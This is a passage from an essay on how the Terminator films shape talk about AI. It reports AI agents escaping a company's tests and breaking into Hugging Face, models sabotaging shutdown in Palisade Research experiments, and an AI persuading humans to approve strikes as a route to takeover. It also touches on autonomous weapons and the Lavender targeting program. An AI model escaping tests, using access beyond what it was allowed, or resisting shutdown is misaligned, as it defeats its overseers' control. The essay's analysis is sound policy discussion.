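The film reappeared in the news in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr (2026) explain in an Associated Press report, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July. The attack had begun on 11 July, so the name marks the day the news spread, not the day the attack began. Hardly anyone outside the two companies could have noticed the attack while it was happening, unlike Judgment Day in *Terminator 2*.

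Kellman and Bahr write that Skynet now looks more like a forecast, but add that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". The comparison is fair in one respect, because AI systems got out of a test and did something their makers had not intended. It is misleading about the systems' motive and number, because someone who heard only the nickname might imagine a single self-aware machine defending itself rather than hundreds of agents trying to pass their tests. The film has plausibly given people the wrong picture here, though nobody has measured what readers took from the name.

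In 2016, General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, borrowed from the film when he spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", the problem of machines that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. A state or some other group might use such a machine against its enemies, and it would have "no conscience". The enemy in Selva's case would still be human, because the weapon would follow its owner's orders, whereas Skynet turns on its owner.

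Israel's military has used a program called Lavender to rank people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. A Reddit user joked that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name, although the military says that analysts and senior officers check possible targets independently.

This loose use of the film could confuse policy. A rule that a human must approve every strike would address Selva's problem, if armies obeyed it, but it would do nothing about agents that escape from a company's tests or an AI that persuades the human to approve a strike. So officials could announce that they had prevented "the Terminator" while leaving the main routes to an AI takeover open.

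Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, argues that such stories affect how people think about intelligent machines, and quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru on pop culture's "huge power" to do so. Selva's phrase shows that officials find the film useful for explaining a problem, but not that they would have made different decisions without it. A general has good reason to mention a well-known film to make a point clear, even if the film did not shape the general's opinion.

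Writers can also use the film's mistakes to warn readers of a different danger. VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong*, from late 2025, criticizes the films' doomsdays as "big and loud" and says the people who control AI are the more pressing worry. But it credits Cameron with anticipating machines that protect themselves, and cites experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down.

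Cameron has become more willing to treat the story as a warning. In a 2024 video, he said that "the Skynet problem" was "an actual thing". Kellman and Bahr doubt that the story began as a warning, since the idea is said to have come from a fever dream. Some of Cameron's objections to AI are not about war. *Quote of the day by filmmaker James Cameron on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, August 2026) features his description of AI in the creative industries as "all of human art and human experience put into a blender".

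In a 2023 interview with the Canadian broadcaster CTV, Cameron called the weaponisation of AI "the biggest danger" and said, "You have no ability to de-escalate." If machines fought each other too fast for people to stop them, people would have little time to correct a misjudgement or negotiate a settlement. This warning differs from Cameron's film, in which the survivors have decades to organise.
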